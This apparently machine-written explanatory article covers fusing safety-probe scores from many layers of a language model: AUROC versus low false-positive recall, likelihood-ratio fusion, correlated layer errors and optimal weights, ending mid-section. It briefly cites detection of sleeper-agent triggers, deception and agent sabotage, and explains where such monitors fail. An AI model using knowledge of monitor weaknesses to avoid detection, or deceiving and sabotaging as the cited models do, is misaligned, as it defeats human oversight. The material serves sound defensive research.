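# Combining Safety Signals from Many Layers of a Neural Network

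## Layers, probes and the scores they produce

Developers who run large language models need to notice when a conversation turns dangerous or when a model misleads its user. They can read the text that goes in and comes out, and also the numbers that the network computes in between. A small classifier called a probe turns those numbers into a score, which is higher for more suspicious cases. Probes need little extra computing power, because the network computes the numbers anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built a filter against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). In this filter, a probe screens all traffic and passes only the suspicious part to a slower classifier. The system needs less than a fortieth of the computing power that a separate language model would need to read every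 exchange.

A network has dozens of processing steps, or layers, and a developer can attach a probe after each one. Probing all L layers produces L scores that partly repeat each other and partly disagree, but the developer has to make a single decision, whether to flag the case or let it pass. Engineers faced the same problem when fusing readings from several sensors, as did statisticians when pooling forecasts from several experts. Both groups developed rules that developers can try on layers.

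### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of d numbers. The vectors then pass through the layers in order. At each layer the network computes an update from the token's own vector and those of the tokens before it, and adds the update to what was already there:

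h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + u_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ and u_ℓ is that layer's update. This running total is called the residual stream, and the numbers in h_ℓ are the activations at layer ℓ. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) probed seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models. The smallest has 24 layers and the largest has 80.

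Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so whatever layer 10 added is normally still there at layer 11, and often at layer 30, unless a later update cancels it. Neighbouring layers therefore hold much of the same information, though later updates can change the form in which a classifier receives it.

### From a vector to a score

A linear probe at layer ℓ multiplies each number in h_ℓ by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

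s_ℓ = w_ℓ · h_ℓ + b_ℓ

The result, s_ℓ, is the layer score. For a vector of only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and a constant of −0.6, the score would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.5. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far the vector extends along it.

To find the probe's weights, a researcher runs labelled examples through the network, saves h_ℓ for each, and fits a logistic regression. The fitted weights push σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) towards 1 on unsafe examples and towards 0 on safe ones. A score of 0.5 gives σ = 0.62, but this can be read as a 62 per cent probability only if the probe is well calibrated, meaning that about 62 per cent of examples with that score are unsafe. The mass-mean probe is a cruder method that skips the fitting and uses the average unsafe vector minus the average safe one as its weights.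 Neither method changes the network itself.

These classifiers are much smaller than the models they monitor. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts labelled for whether the model states something it has reason to know is false. On a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, where d is 4,096, each linear probe has 4,097 parameters (one weight per number in h_ℓ, plus the constant). Before applying the weights, they also divide h_ℓ by the typical length of the vectors at that layer, so that layers with longer vectors don't produce larger scores just because of that length.

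Each layer produces one vector for every token in a text. Some probes read only the last token's vector, while others score every token and keep the average or the maximum. This choice is separate from the problem of combining layers, and s_ℓ denotes the resulting single score for layer ℓ.

### Why a high AUROC can mislead

To turn scores into decisions, someone sets a threshold and flags every case that scores above it. The false-positive rate is the share of safe cases flagged, and recall is the share of unsafe cases flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies, and the area under it (AUROC) summarizes all thresholds in one number. AUROC equals the probability that a random unsafe case scores above a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

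Nobody would use most of those thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that a classifier flagged 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Their final system flagged 0.05 per cent of Anthropic's production traffic. Almost all such traffic is harmless, so these figures are close to false-positive rates.

Two hypothetical detectors each score 100,000 safe conversations and 100 unsafe ones. Detector A's scores for safe and unsafe conversations form two bell curves of equal width, with means 2.33 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.95. Detector B ranks 1,000 of the safe conversations, such as those about chemistry homework, above every unsafe one and the other 99,000 below. Its AUROC is 0.99.

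| False-positive rate | Safe cases flagged | Unsafe cases caught by A (AUROC 0.95) | Unsafe cases caught by B (AUROC 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 85 | 100 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 22 | 0 |

Detector B catches every unsafe case at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent but none at 0.1 per cent, because the homework uses up all hundred allowed false alarms before the threshold is low enough to catch an unsafe case. Detector A has a lower AUROC but still catches 22 at the lower rate.

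Measured detectors show milder versions of this. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents (models that act through software tools), reports a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 that caught only 64 per cent of unsafe cases under a 5 per cent false-positive budget and 74 per cent under a 10 per cent budget, short of the 80 per cent required at both. AUROC can also understate an advantage. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probes with language models that read an agent's actions and look for sabotage. On one benchmark, the best AUROCs were 98.7 per cent for the probes and 97.7 per cent for the text monitors. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, though, on the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, one of the probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a strong text monitor.

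False alarms are an even bigger problem when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 and a threshold chosen to catch 80 per cent of attacks. If 2 per cent of cases are attacks, it raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If only 0.1 per cent of cases are attacks, the same detector has the same AUROC, but only one in 250 of its alerts is real.

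For this reason, many probe studies now report recall at a fixed low false-positive rate alongside AUROC, and *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) argues that this recall can matter more than AUROC in high-stakes monitoring. The usual rate is 1 per cent. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set their threshold to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat and caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses. But that false-positive rate is ten to twenty times higher than the ones Cunningham and colleagues allowed.

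### Why not pick the best layer?

The simplest way to handle L scores is to keep only one. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a typical approach, training a probe at each of 32 layers, testing each probe on held-out portions of the training data, and keeping the earliest layer with the highest AUROC.

In *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling*, Nordby, Pais and Parrack (2026) found that the best layer varies across models and across tasks, so they used ensembles of several layers. If layer 20 works best for one model and one kind of deception, there is little reason to expect it to work best for others.

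How much the best layer varies depends on what else changes. With the task fixed (telling true statements from false ones) and the models all from one family, Wu and Wei found the best layer at 16 of 24, 19 of 28 and 64 of 80 for three sizes of Qwen2.5. As a rule of thumb, then, the best layer in that setting is two-thirds to four-fifths of the way through. This pattern does not hold across families. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, looked for the layer that best separates test prompts from ordinary use, and over 20 models it ranged from layer 1 to layer 46. For Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, it was layer 46 before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant and layer 16 after it. Some of this spread is probably noise, because when many layers score almost equally well, small accidents in the data determine which one scores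 highest. That is also a reason not to put much weight on the top-scoring layer.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) trained probes on general examples of lying and tested them on other kinds of lie. In one model, moving a logistic-regression probe from 20 per cent of the network's depth to 66 per cent raised AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84 on lies in which the model tries to convince a user of something false about itself. The same move lowered AUROC from 0.64 to 0.31 on lies in which the model gives a wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question, so no single depth suited both kinds.

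In the same experiment, the researchers also trained a probe on half of each test set and tested it on the other half. On the multiple-choice lies, it reached 0.75 at the shallow depth and 0.82 at the deeper one. The comparison is loose because this probe read activations from a different point in the conversation, after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. But it seems that the information was available at both depths, and that what changed was whether a direction learned from other lies could still detect these.

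### Early fusion, late fusion and stacking

If no single layer is safe to rely on, we can use several, for example layers 10, 20 and 30 of a network with d = 4,096.

Early fusion joins the three vectors end to end into a single vector of 12,288 numbers and trains one classifier on it. Cunningham and colleagues build their multi-layer probes this way. Late fusion keeps three separate probes and combines their scores with a rule such as the average or the maximum. Hollinsworth and colleagues use both designs. Their late-fusion version uses six layers between 30 and 90 per cent of the network's depth, applies σ to each layer's score and takes the plain average. It excludes any layer whose probe barely learned during training, but none of the six had to be excluded.

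Stacking is late fusion with learned weights. A second classifier takes the three scores as its input and fits

S = a₁₀s₁₀ + a₂₀s₂₀ + a₃₀s₃₀ + c

on labelled examples, preferably ones the probes didn't train on, since a probe's scores on its own training data look better than they should.

Whether a case is flagged can depend on the rule used to combine the scores. Suppose the three scores are 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and a case is flagged when its combined score is above zero. The average is 0.5 and the maximum is 2.0, so both rules flag the case. But if stacking has learned the weights 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 with c = 0, because layer 30 was the most reliable on the training data, then S = −0.45 and the case is not flagged.

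With linear probes, stacking and early fusion are closely related. Substituting the formula for each s_ℓ into the one for S shows that S is a weighted sum of all 12,288 activations, which is also what a linear early-fusion classifier computes. Early fusion can set all 12,288 weights together, so it can find a pattern that appears only when two layers are read jointly. Stacking has already fixed a direction within each layer and can only adjust how much each of the three layers counts, so it is less flexible but has only four numbers left to fit.

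### What makes the combination hard

**Layer scores are correlated.** Anthropic's 2024 *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* examined models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. Linear probes at a wide range of middle layers could detect whether a prompt would set off the bad behaviour. This helps detection, but it limits how much evidence is gained by combining layers. Three nearly identical scores provide about as much evidence as one, and a rule that counts them as three separate findings will be far too confident. The scores also share errors, so if the probe at layer 20 misclassifies a homework question, the probe at layer 21 probably will too.

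**The data for fitting weights are limited.** Wu and Wei compared a probe that reads one layer at the last token with one that reads every layer at every token. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the first has 3,584 weights and the second has 100,352. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the smaller probe was better up to about 9,100 labelled examples, and the larger one was better beyond that. The probes also differ in which tokens they read, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of adding layers, but one would expect a larger probe to need more data. Many teams will have fewer examples than that, particularly for behaviours so rare that even a few hundred real examples are hard to find. Stacking needs far fewer labels than early fusion, but it still needs some, and correlated scores make its weights harder to estimate.

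**Scores can change their meaning on new data.** The 0.31 that Moustafa and colleagues measured is worse than chance, because the probe tended to score lies below honest answers on those questions. EleutherAI, a research group that took part in a lie-detection competition in July 2026, tested five linear probes and found that each ranked cases backwards on at least one dataset unlike its training data. Smaller shifts in the scores can also cause more false alarms. A threshold that wrongly flagged one safe case in a thousand on the old data may flag ten in a thousand on the new data. Combining layers helps with this only if their scores don't all shift together. If the layer whose scores reverse is the one given the largest weight in training, stacking does worse than a plain average would.

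## Adding evidence from independent detectors

If the probes at different layers made their mistakes independently, one rule for combining them would catch at least as many unsafe cases as any other rule with the same number of false alarms. Engineers had worked out this rule by 1986 for sensors watching for the same target. Probes on a single network don't make independent mistakes, but the rule is still useful because several simpler rules are special cases of it and because it shows how repeated evidence leads to wrong answers.

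### The likelihood ratio

Suppose x is whatever a monitor records about a case: one score, a list of scores or a pattern of alarms. The likelihood ratio compares how probable x is among unsafe cases and among safe ones:

Λ(x) = P(x | unsafe) / P(x | safe)

If x occurs in 30 per cent of unsafe cases and 1 per cent of safe ones, the likelihood ratio Λ is 30. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that the case is safe. We multiply the odds before the observation by Λ to get the odds after it. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the odds that a case is unsafe are 1 to 999, so a ratio of 30 raises them to 30 to 999, a probability of about 2.9 per cent.

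Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, asked which rule makes the best use of an observation. They distinguished two errors, rejecting a true hypothesis and accepting a false one, and recalled Laplace's question of how many judges' votes a court should require to convict a prisoner. Once someone fixes the rate of one error, mathematics can show how to minimize the other, but it can't determine how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. For a safety monitor, this means fixing the false-positive rate and maximizing recall. Their solution is to flag every case whose Λ exceeds a threshold chosen to give the permitted false-positive rate.

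The proof compares the likelihood-ratio rule with any rival that has the same false-positive rate. Because both rules flag the same share of safe cases, the share flagged only by the likelihood-ratio rule equals the share flagged only by the rival. But every case that only the likelihood-ratio rule flags has a ratio above the threshold, and every case that only the rival flags has a ratio at or below it. So the rival can't catch more unsafe cases.

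Λ is hard to find. If each of thirty layers either raises an alarm or doesn't, there are 2³⁰ possible patterns, about a billion, and nobody has enough data to estimate how often each one occurs.

### Why independent evidence adds

Conditional independence removes this difficulty. It means that once we know whether a case is safe or unsafe, one detector's output gives no further information about another's. Detectors can still agree often, because they all fire more on unsafe cases. But the condition rules out correlated mistakes. For example, among safe cases, a false alarm at layer 20 must not make one at layer 21 more likely.

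Under this condition the probability of a whole pattern is the product of the separate probabilities, for safe and for unsafe cases alike. The ratios therefore multiply and their logarithms add:

log Λ(x₁, …, x_L) = log Λ₁(x₁) + … + log Λ_L(x_L)

This holds for continuous scores too. The score from a well-fitted logistic regression estimates the log-odds that a case is unsafe, which differs from the log-likelihood ratio only by a constant for the base rate in the training data. If the layers were independent, adding their raw scores would therefore be the optimal rule. Averaging them would be equally good, since it ranks cases in the same order.

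Chair and Varshney worked out the yes/no version in 1986, for sensors that could send only their decisions to a central processor. Let P_D be a detector's recall and P_F its false-positive rate. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of P_D/P_F and silence has a ratio of (1 − P_D)/(1 − P_F), so the case counts as unsafe when

Σ_firing log(P_D/P_F) + Σ_silent log((1 − P_D)/(1 − P_F)) > log t

The silent terms are negative for any detector that fires more often on unsafe cases than on safe ones.

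The threshold t comes from the base rate and the costs. If correct decisions cost nothing, it pays to flag a case when the probability that it is unsafe, times the cost of a miss, exceeds the probability that it is safe, times the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging gives

t = (P(safe) × cost of a false alarm) / (P(unsafe) × cost of a miss)

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, t is 999 if the two errors are equally bad and about 10 if a miss is a hundred times worse. Often nobody can estimate either the base rate or how bad each error is. *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987) handles this with Neyman and Pearson's approach, which keeps the same sum but sets t to give a chosen false-positive rate.

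### Three layers in agreement and in conflict

Suppose that probes at three layers have the following error rates.

| Detector | P_D | P_F | Ratio if it fires | Ratio if it is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.02 | 30 | 0.41 |

Detector C misses the most unsafe cases, but it rarely fires on safe ones, so its alarm is the strongest evidence in the table that a case is unsafe. The absence of an alarm from C is only weak evidence that a case is safe. Detector A misses fewer unsafe cases but fires more often on safe ones, so the absence of an alarm from A is the best sign that a case is safe, while its alarm is weaker evidence than C's.

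If all three fire, the ratio is 9 × 8 × 30 = 2,160. (In natural logarithms, 2.20 + 2.08 + 3.40 = 7.68.) At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the odds become 2,160 to 999, so the probability that the case is unsafe is about 68 per cent.

If A and C fire but B does not, the ratio falls to 9 × 30 × 0.22 = 60 and the probability to 5.7 per cent. If A and B fire but C does not, the ratio is 9 × 8 × 0.41 = 29 and the probability is 2.9 per cent. Both cases have two alarms out of three, but the first is about twice as likely to be unsafe.

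Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the detectors are independent. If B and C were copies of A, three alarms would be one alarm reported three times. The correct ratio would be 9, giving a probability of about 0.9 per cent, but the formula would multiply 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 and give 42 per cent. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, warn against a version of this mistake, in which one sensor's decision reaches the processor by several routes and the repeats are counted as additional sensors. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so they are probably closer to several reports from one sensor than to several sensors.

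### AND, OR and majority votes

Many systems count alarms and flag a case when the count reaches a threshold. A threshold of one is the OR rule, a threshold of all K is the AND rule, and a threshold of more than half is a majority vote. In late fusion, flagging a case when its maximum layer score exceeds a threshold is equivalent to OR with the same threshold at every layer, and using the minimum score instead is equivalent to AND.

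When all detectors have the same P_D and P_F, counting is optimal. Each extra alarm raises the sum by the same amount, log[P_D(1 − P_F) / (P_F(1 − P_D))], so the sum depends only on how many detectors fired. The number of alarms to require depends on the base rate and on how bad misses and false alarms are. When P_D or P_F differs between detectors, a counting rule is optimal for some thresholds and not for others. For A, B and C, the formula can produce seven rules, depending on t. The table gives four of them, with their performance if the detectors are independent.

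| Rule | False-positive rate | Recall | Optimal at a 1-in-1,000 base rate if one miss costs as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: all three fire | 0.02% | 43% | 0.5 to 17 false alarms |
| A and C fire, whatever B does | 0.2% | 54% | 17 to 34 false alarms |
| Majority: at least two fire | 1.4% | 88% | 37 to 1,200 false alarms |
| OR: at least one fires | 21% | 99% | 2,800 to 99,000 false alarms |

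So an unweighted majority vote is exactly optimal for a wide range of trade-offs between false positives and missed detections, even though these detectors differ considerably. The weights matter mainly when a developer wants a false-positive rate between those of the AND rule and the majority vote. This is a realistic case for safety monitors, which must have very low false-positive rates.

AND and OR get worse as detectors are added. With ten independent detectors like A, AND catches only 35 per cent of unsafe cases and OR flags 65 per cent of safe ones. Raising or lowering each detector's own threshold can partly compensate, but *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997), a review of the field, reports that both rules remain suboptimal for large numbers of sensors.

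When detectors are independent, combining them with a good rule can greatly improve accuracy. Thomopoulos and colleagues took four identical detectors, each with a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and flagged a case when at least two fired. Recall rose to 0.9995 and the false-positive rate fell to 0.014. They also proved that raising recall at a fixed false-positive rate requires at least three identical yes/no detectors. With two, flagging only when both fire (AND) lowers both recall and the false-positive rate, while flagging when either fires (OR) raises both. Choosing randomly between the two rules to restore the original false-positive rate also restores the original recall.

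Their example also shows how much information a yes/no decision discards. Using the four sensors' raw measurements, the best rule reached a recall of 0.9998 at a false-positive rate of 0.001, fourteen times lower than with yes/no decisions. Adding one bit to each decision to indicate whether the sensor was confident recovered most of the difference, with the same recall at a false-positive rate of 0.0013. The sensors sent decisions because transmission capacity was limited. Layer scores are already on the same computer, so there is little reason to turn them into yes/no alarms before combining them.

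### Knowing the error rates

To use the weighted rule, a developer needs P_D and P_F for every detector. In *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability*, Ciuonzo and Salvo Rossi (2013) point out that P_D is harder to get, because it depends on the event itself, which may be unlike anything seen before. P_F depends on the detector's threshold and on ordinary background noise, which engineers can measure. Detectors for attacks on language models have the same problem with P_D, since a new attack may not resemble earlier ones.

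Even P_F is hard to estimate when it is small. If a developer tests detector C on 100 safe cases and sees two false alarms, the estimated ratio for an alarm is 30. With one false alarm it would have been 60, and with four it would have been 15. With none, the ratio would have been infinite, and a single alarm from C would override all other evidence.

Knowing P_F alone isn't enough to set the weights. Ciuonzo and Salvo Rossi propose a rule that doesn't use P_D. If no transmission errors occur, it gives each alarm a weight of 1/√(P_F(1 − P_F)), which is 3.3 for A and for B and 7.1 for C. An alarm from C alone then outranks alarms from A and B together, although the true ratio is 0.74 for C alone and 29 for A and B together. They derived the rule for signals so weak that P_D is barely above P_F, which is far from the case here. Simply counting alarms requires neither rate and would rank these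 two patterns correctly.

Even with correct error rates, the rule can fail if the detectors share mistakes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three language models as judges, two of which tend to make the same errors. A rule that assumes independence picks the wrong label even with the true error rates of all three. A similar problem occurs if we add an exact copy of B to detectors A and B above. If only A fires, the correct ratio is 9 × 0.22 = 2. If B and its copy fire and A is silent, the correct ratio is 8 × 0.11 = 0.9. Counting B twice changes these ratios to 0.4 and 7.1, so the second case wrongly ranks above the first.

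This reversal is worse than overconfidence. A developer can correct for inflated sums by setting the threshold on real safe traffic, which gives the combined score the intended false-positive rate however dependent the detectors are, but no threshold can correct a wrong ranking. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Kam, Zhu and Gray, 1992) extends Chair and Varshney's formula to dependent detectors, but the extended formula requires correlations of every order among them.

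### Estimating the rates without labels

Since labelled attacks are scarce, each detector's error rates can be estimated from the decisions of the other detectors instead. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* (1996) describes a simple way to do this. The system combines the decisions of all the other detectors, treats the result as the true answer, and counts how often the detector being tested fires when that answer is "unsafe" and when it is "safe". It skips cases where the combined decision looks unreliable. A better-known method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates the true labels and every source's error rates together, using each estimate to improve the other.

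Weighting detectors by how often they agree can work well when their errors are independent, because the other detectors will usually outvote a mistake. It fails when errors are shared, because the more mistakes the detectors have in common, the more accurate they look and the more weight they get. For example, three copies of detector A always agree, so each one appears to have a recall of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.

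Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, criticise this whole family of methods for assuming that detectors make independent errors. Two detectors that wrongly accept 10 per cent and 5 per cent of false claims will both accept 0.5 per cent of false claims if their errors are independent, but up to 5 per cent if they aren't. In experiments with 15 open models, the errors of probes on two different models had a correlation of 0.28. The errors of probes on two layers of the same model are probably more correlated than that.

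Adding more detectors or more unlabelled data doesn't solve the problem. Chang and Zhang (2026) prove in *Multi-Agent Screening* that when the outputs of several AI agents depend on the truth only through a shared representation, the pattern of agreement can be exactly the same whether the consensus is right or wrong. Dawid and Skene's method can recover each agent's error rates with respect to a hidden category, but that category may not be the one the developer cares about. For example, if every layer's probe fires on chemistry, including chemistry homework, the method may measure how well each probe detects chemistry.

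Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models on judging how one sentence relates to another, taking the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02 per cent. On one dataset, a plain majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of items and Dawid and Skene's method on 70.7 per cent. On another, Dawid and Skene's method did slightly better than the majority vote (89.5 against 88.7). Weighting each judge by its accuracy on labelled items raised the score on the first dataset only from 72.0 to 72.2. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent, so almost none of the shortfall came from not knowing how accurate each judge was.

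## How much a correlated layer adds

The layers of a single network probably share even more mistakes than Kohli's nine separate judges did, so a second layer usually adds less than a second model would. How much a layer adds depends on how well it separates safe from unsafe cases and how strongly its errors correlate with those of the layers already in use. If a developer knows both, a short formula gives the best weights, some of which can be negative.

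### Why layers repeat each other

Layers carry overlapping information because they all add to the same residual stream. The network also computes each layer entirely from the one before, so the vectors at layer 21, taken across all tokens, can't hold any information about the input that the vectors at layer 20 lacked. But the vector at a single token can gain information, because a layer can bring it in from earlier tokens. A probe that reads only the last token may find information at layer 30 that was present only at earlier tokens at layer 10.

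Later layers can also put information that earlier layers already hold into a form that a linear probe can read. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question. Let a be +1 if it answers yes and −1 if it answers no, and let b be +1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no. The model's answer is correct when a = b and wrong when they differ. If layer 10 stores a and b along two separate directions, a linear probe there can only compute w₁a + w₂b + c. The two correct cases then have an average score of c, and so do the two wrong ones, so no choice of weights separates correct answers from wrong ones. If a later layer computes the product ab and stores it along its own direction, a linear probe at that layer separates them perfectly.

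*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed training a linear probe at every layer to measure how suitable that layer's features are for classification, and tested this on two image-recognition networks. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) applied the idea to networks that make predictions from tables of data. Probes transferred better from earlier layers to later ones than in the other direction, which suggests that later layers keep the earlier features and add new ones.

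In language models, readability peaks before the last layer. When Wu and Wei tested probes on true and false statements, an earlier layer did better than the last one at all seven model sizes. With 100,000 labelled examples, moving from the last layer to the best one lowered the probe's error by 0.018 to 0.085. They also replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, which could in principle read a pattern such as ab. With a million labels, this changed AUROC by −0.001 on average over 13 models, with a spread of 0.011. For this task, linear probes seem to miss little that a slightly more flexible probe would find.

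### Overall and within-class correlation

Two detectors with independent errors still have correlated scores, because both respond to unsafe cases. Suppose each has a separation d′ of 2, meaning that the mean scores of unsafe and safe cases are two within-class standard deviations apart. On a test set that is half unsafe, the correlation between their scores is 0.5. If both detectors improve to a d′ of 3, the correlation rises to 0.69. If d′ stays at 2 but only one case in a thousand is unsafe, it falls to 0.004. In all three situations the detectors are conditionally independent given the class, so adding their log-likelihood ratios is correct. The overall correlation mostly reflects how good the detectors are and what fraction of the test set is unsafe.

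The within-class correlation ρ removes this effect. A developer calculates it separately for safe cases and unsafe cases. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) makes a similar correction before comparing units inside a network. It subtracts each unit's average score for each class, because units with similar averages would otherwise look correlated even if their scores varied independently from one input to the next.

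Viswanathan and Varshney explain that sensors can be correlated within a class because they share noise or because the signal varies from case to case. For layers, chemistry homework acts as shared noise because it is safe but raises many layers' scores. The signal varies because some unsafe requests are more blatant than others, so a blatant request may score high at every layer and a subtle one low. Because the two causes affect different cases, the correlation ρ can differ between the safe and unsafe classes.

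Cunningham and colleagues measured something close to a within-class correlation by comparing their classifiers' scores on jailbreak attempts only. Their probe was less correlated with a separate language model trained as a classifier than two such language models were with each other. Combining the probe with a language model also stopped more attacks than combining two language models. Published within-class correlations between layers of the same model are hard to find, but we can roughly estimate them from how much averaging helps, as shown below.

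### The best weights

The standard model for correlated scores treats the L layer scores of a case as a vector s. Among safe cases, s follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ₀. Among unsafe cases the mean is μ₁, and the spread is the same. Two quantities then describe everything that matters:

- δ = μ₁ − μ₀, the list of differences between the unsafe and safe means, one for each layer
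- Σ, the within-class covariance matrix, which holds each score's variance on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of scores elsewhere

If we rescale each layer's scores to a within-class standard deviation of 1, each entry of δ is that layer's d′, and each off-diagonal entry of Σ is the correlation ρ between two layers.

Now combine the scores with weights w. The combined score w·s has a mean difference of w·δ and a within-class variance of wᵀΣw, so its separation is

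d′ = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw)

The weights that make this as large as possible, and the separation they achieve, are

w = Σ⁻¹δ  and  d′² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

In this model, these weights also give the log-likelihood ratio, δᵀΣ⁻¹(s − m), where m is the midpoint between the two means. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule, even a non-linear one, can then do better. If the safe and unsafe classes have different covariances, the log-likelihood ratio also contains squares and products of the scores, so a weighted sum is no longer exactly optimal.

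When the layers are independent, Σ has zeros off its diagonal. The formula then reduces to the sum of separate log-likelihood ratios, and d′² is the sum of the layers' own squared separations, so combinations are easier to compare by d′² than by d′. The AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For example, a d′ of 2 gives an AUROC of 0.92.

### Why forty layers can be worth about one

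Suppose that L layers are equally good and every pair has the same within-class correlation ρ. We can then split the noise in each score into a part that all layers share, with variance ρ, and a private part with variance 1 − ρ. The best weights are equal by symmetry. Averaging reduces the private part L-fold but leaves the shared part untouched, so the variance of the average is ρ + (1 − ρ)/L. Compared with a single layer, d′² grows by a factor of

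L / (1 + (L − 1)ρ)

This is the effective number of layers, meaning the number of independent layers that would do equally well.

| ρ | 2 layers | 5 layers | 40 layers | No limit on layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 40.00 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 3.57 | 8.16 | 10.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The effective number of layers can't exceed 1/ρ, however many we add. At ρ = 0.9, forty layers are equivalent to 1.11 independent ones. If a single layer has a d′ of 2, all forty together have a d′ of 2.11, and AUROC rises from 0.92 to 0.93. The second layer alone provides almost half of this improvement.

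Treating the forty layers as independent also overstates the evidence 36-fold. The correct log-likelihood ratio is the sum of the forty separate ones divided by 1 + (L − 1)ρ, and this divisor is 36.1. Assuming independence leaves out the division. Suppose the correct log-likelihood ratio is 0.5, which is weak evidence that a case is unsafe. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the probability that the case is unsafe is then about 0.16 per cent. The undivided sum is 18, which gives a probability above 99.99 per cent. In this symmetrical setup the error doesn't change how cases rank, so it misleads only someone who reads the score as a probability.

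Real layers appear to be at least this redundant when they are close together. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained probes to tell factual answers from made-up ones, using three language models and three datasets. They then averaged the probabilities from the probes on the five layers that did best in cross-validation on the training data. These layers were usually neighbours. The average beat the best single layer in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but only by 0.0004 to 0.0086 in AUROC. The mean AUROC was 0.954 for the five layers and 0.952 for the best one.

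In the Gaussian model, those two figures correspond to d′ values of about 2.38 and 2.35. The five layers are therefore worth about 1.02 independent ones, which implies a ρ of about 0.97. Five independent layers of the same quality would have reached an AUROC of 0.9999. The true ρ is probably somewhat lower than 0.97, because the other four layers were a little weaker than the best and the researchers identified the best layer with hindsight. Both make averaging look less useful than it would be for equal layers. The AUROCs are also rounded, and a difference of 0.001 in either one shifts the estimate noticeably. Still, these results are hard to explain if neighbouring layers make mostly separate mistakes.

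### When a weaker layer helps

Layers that differ in quality behave in a less obvious way. Suppose one layer has a separation of 2 and another has 1.5, both scores have a within-class standard deviation of 1, and ρ = 0.9. Then

δ = (2, 1.5)  and  Σ⁻¹δ = (2 − 0.9 × 1.5, 1.5 − 0.9 × 2) / 0.19 = (0.65, −0.30) / 0.19

Dividing by 0.19 doesn't change how cases rank, so the best weights are proportional to 0.65 and −0.30. The weaker layer gets a negative weight even though a high score from that layer alone is evidence that a case is unsafe.

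| Rule | d′² | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weights (0.65, −0.30) | 4.47 | 0.933 | 42% |
| Stronger layer alone | 4.00 | 0.921 | 37% |
| Adding log-likelihood ratios as if independent | 3.35 | 0.902 | 31% |
| Equal weights | 3.22 | 0.898 | 30% |

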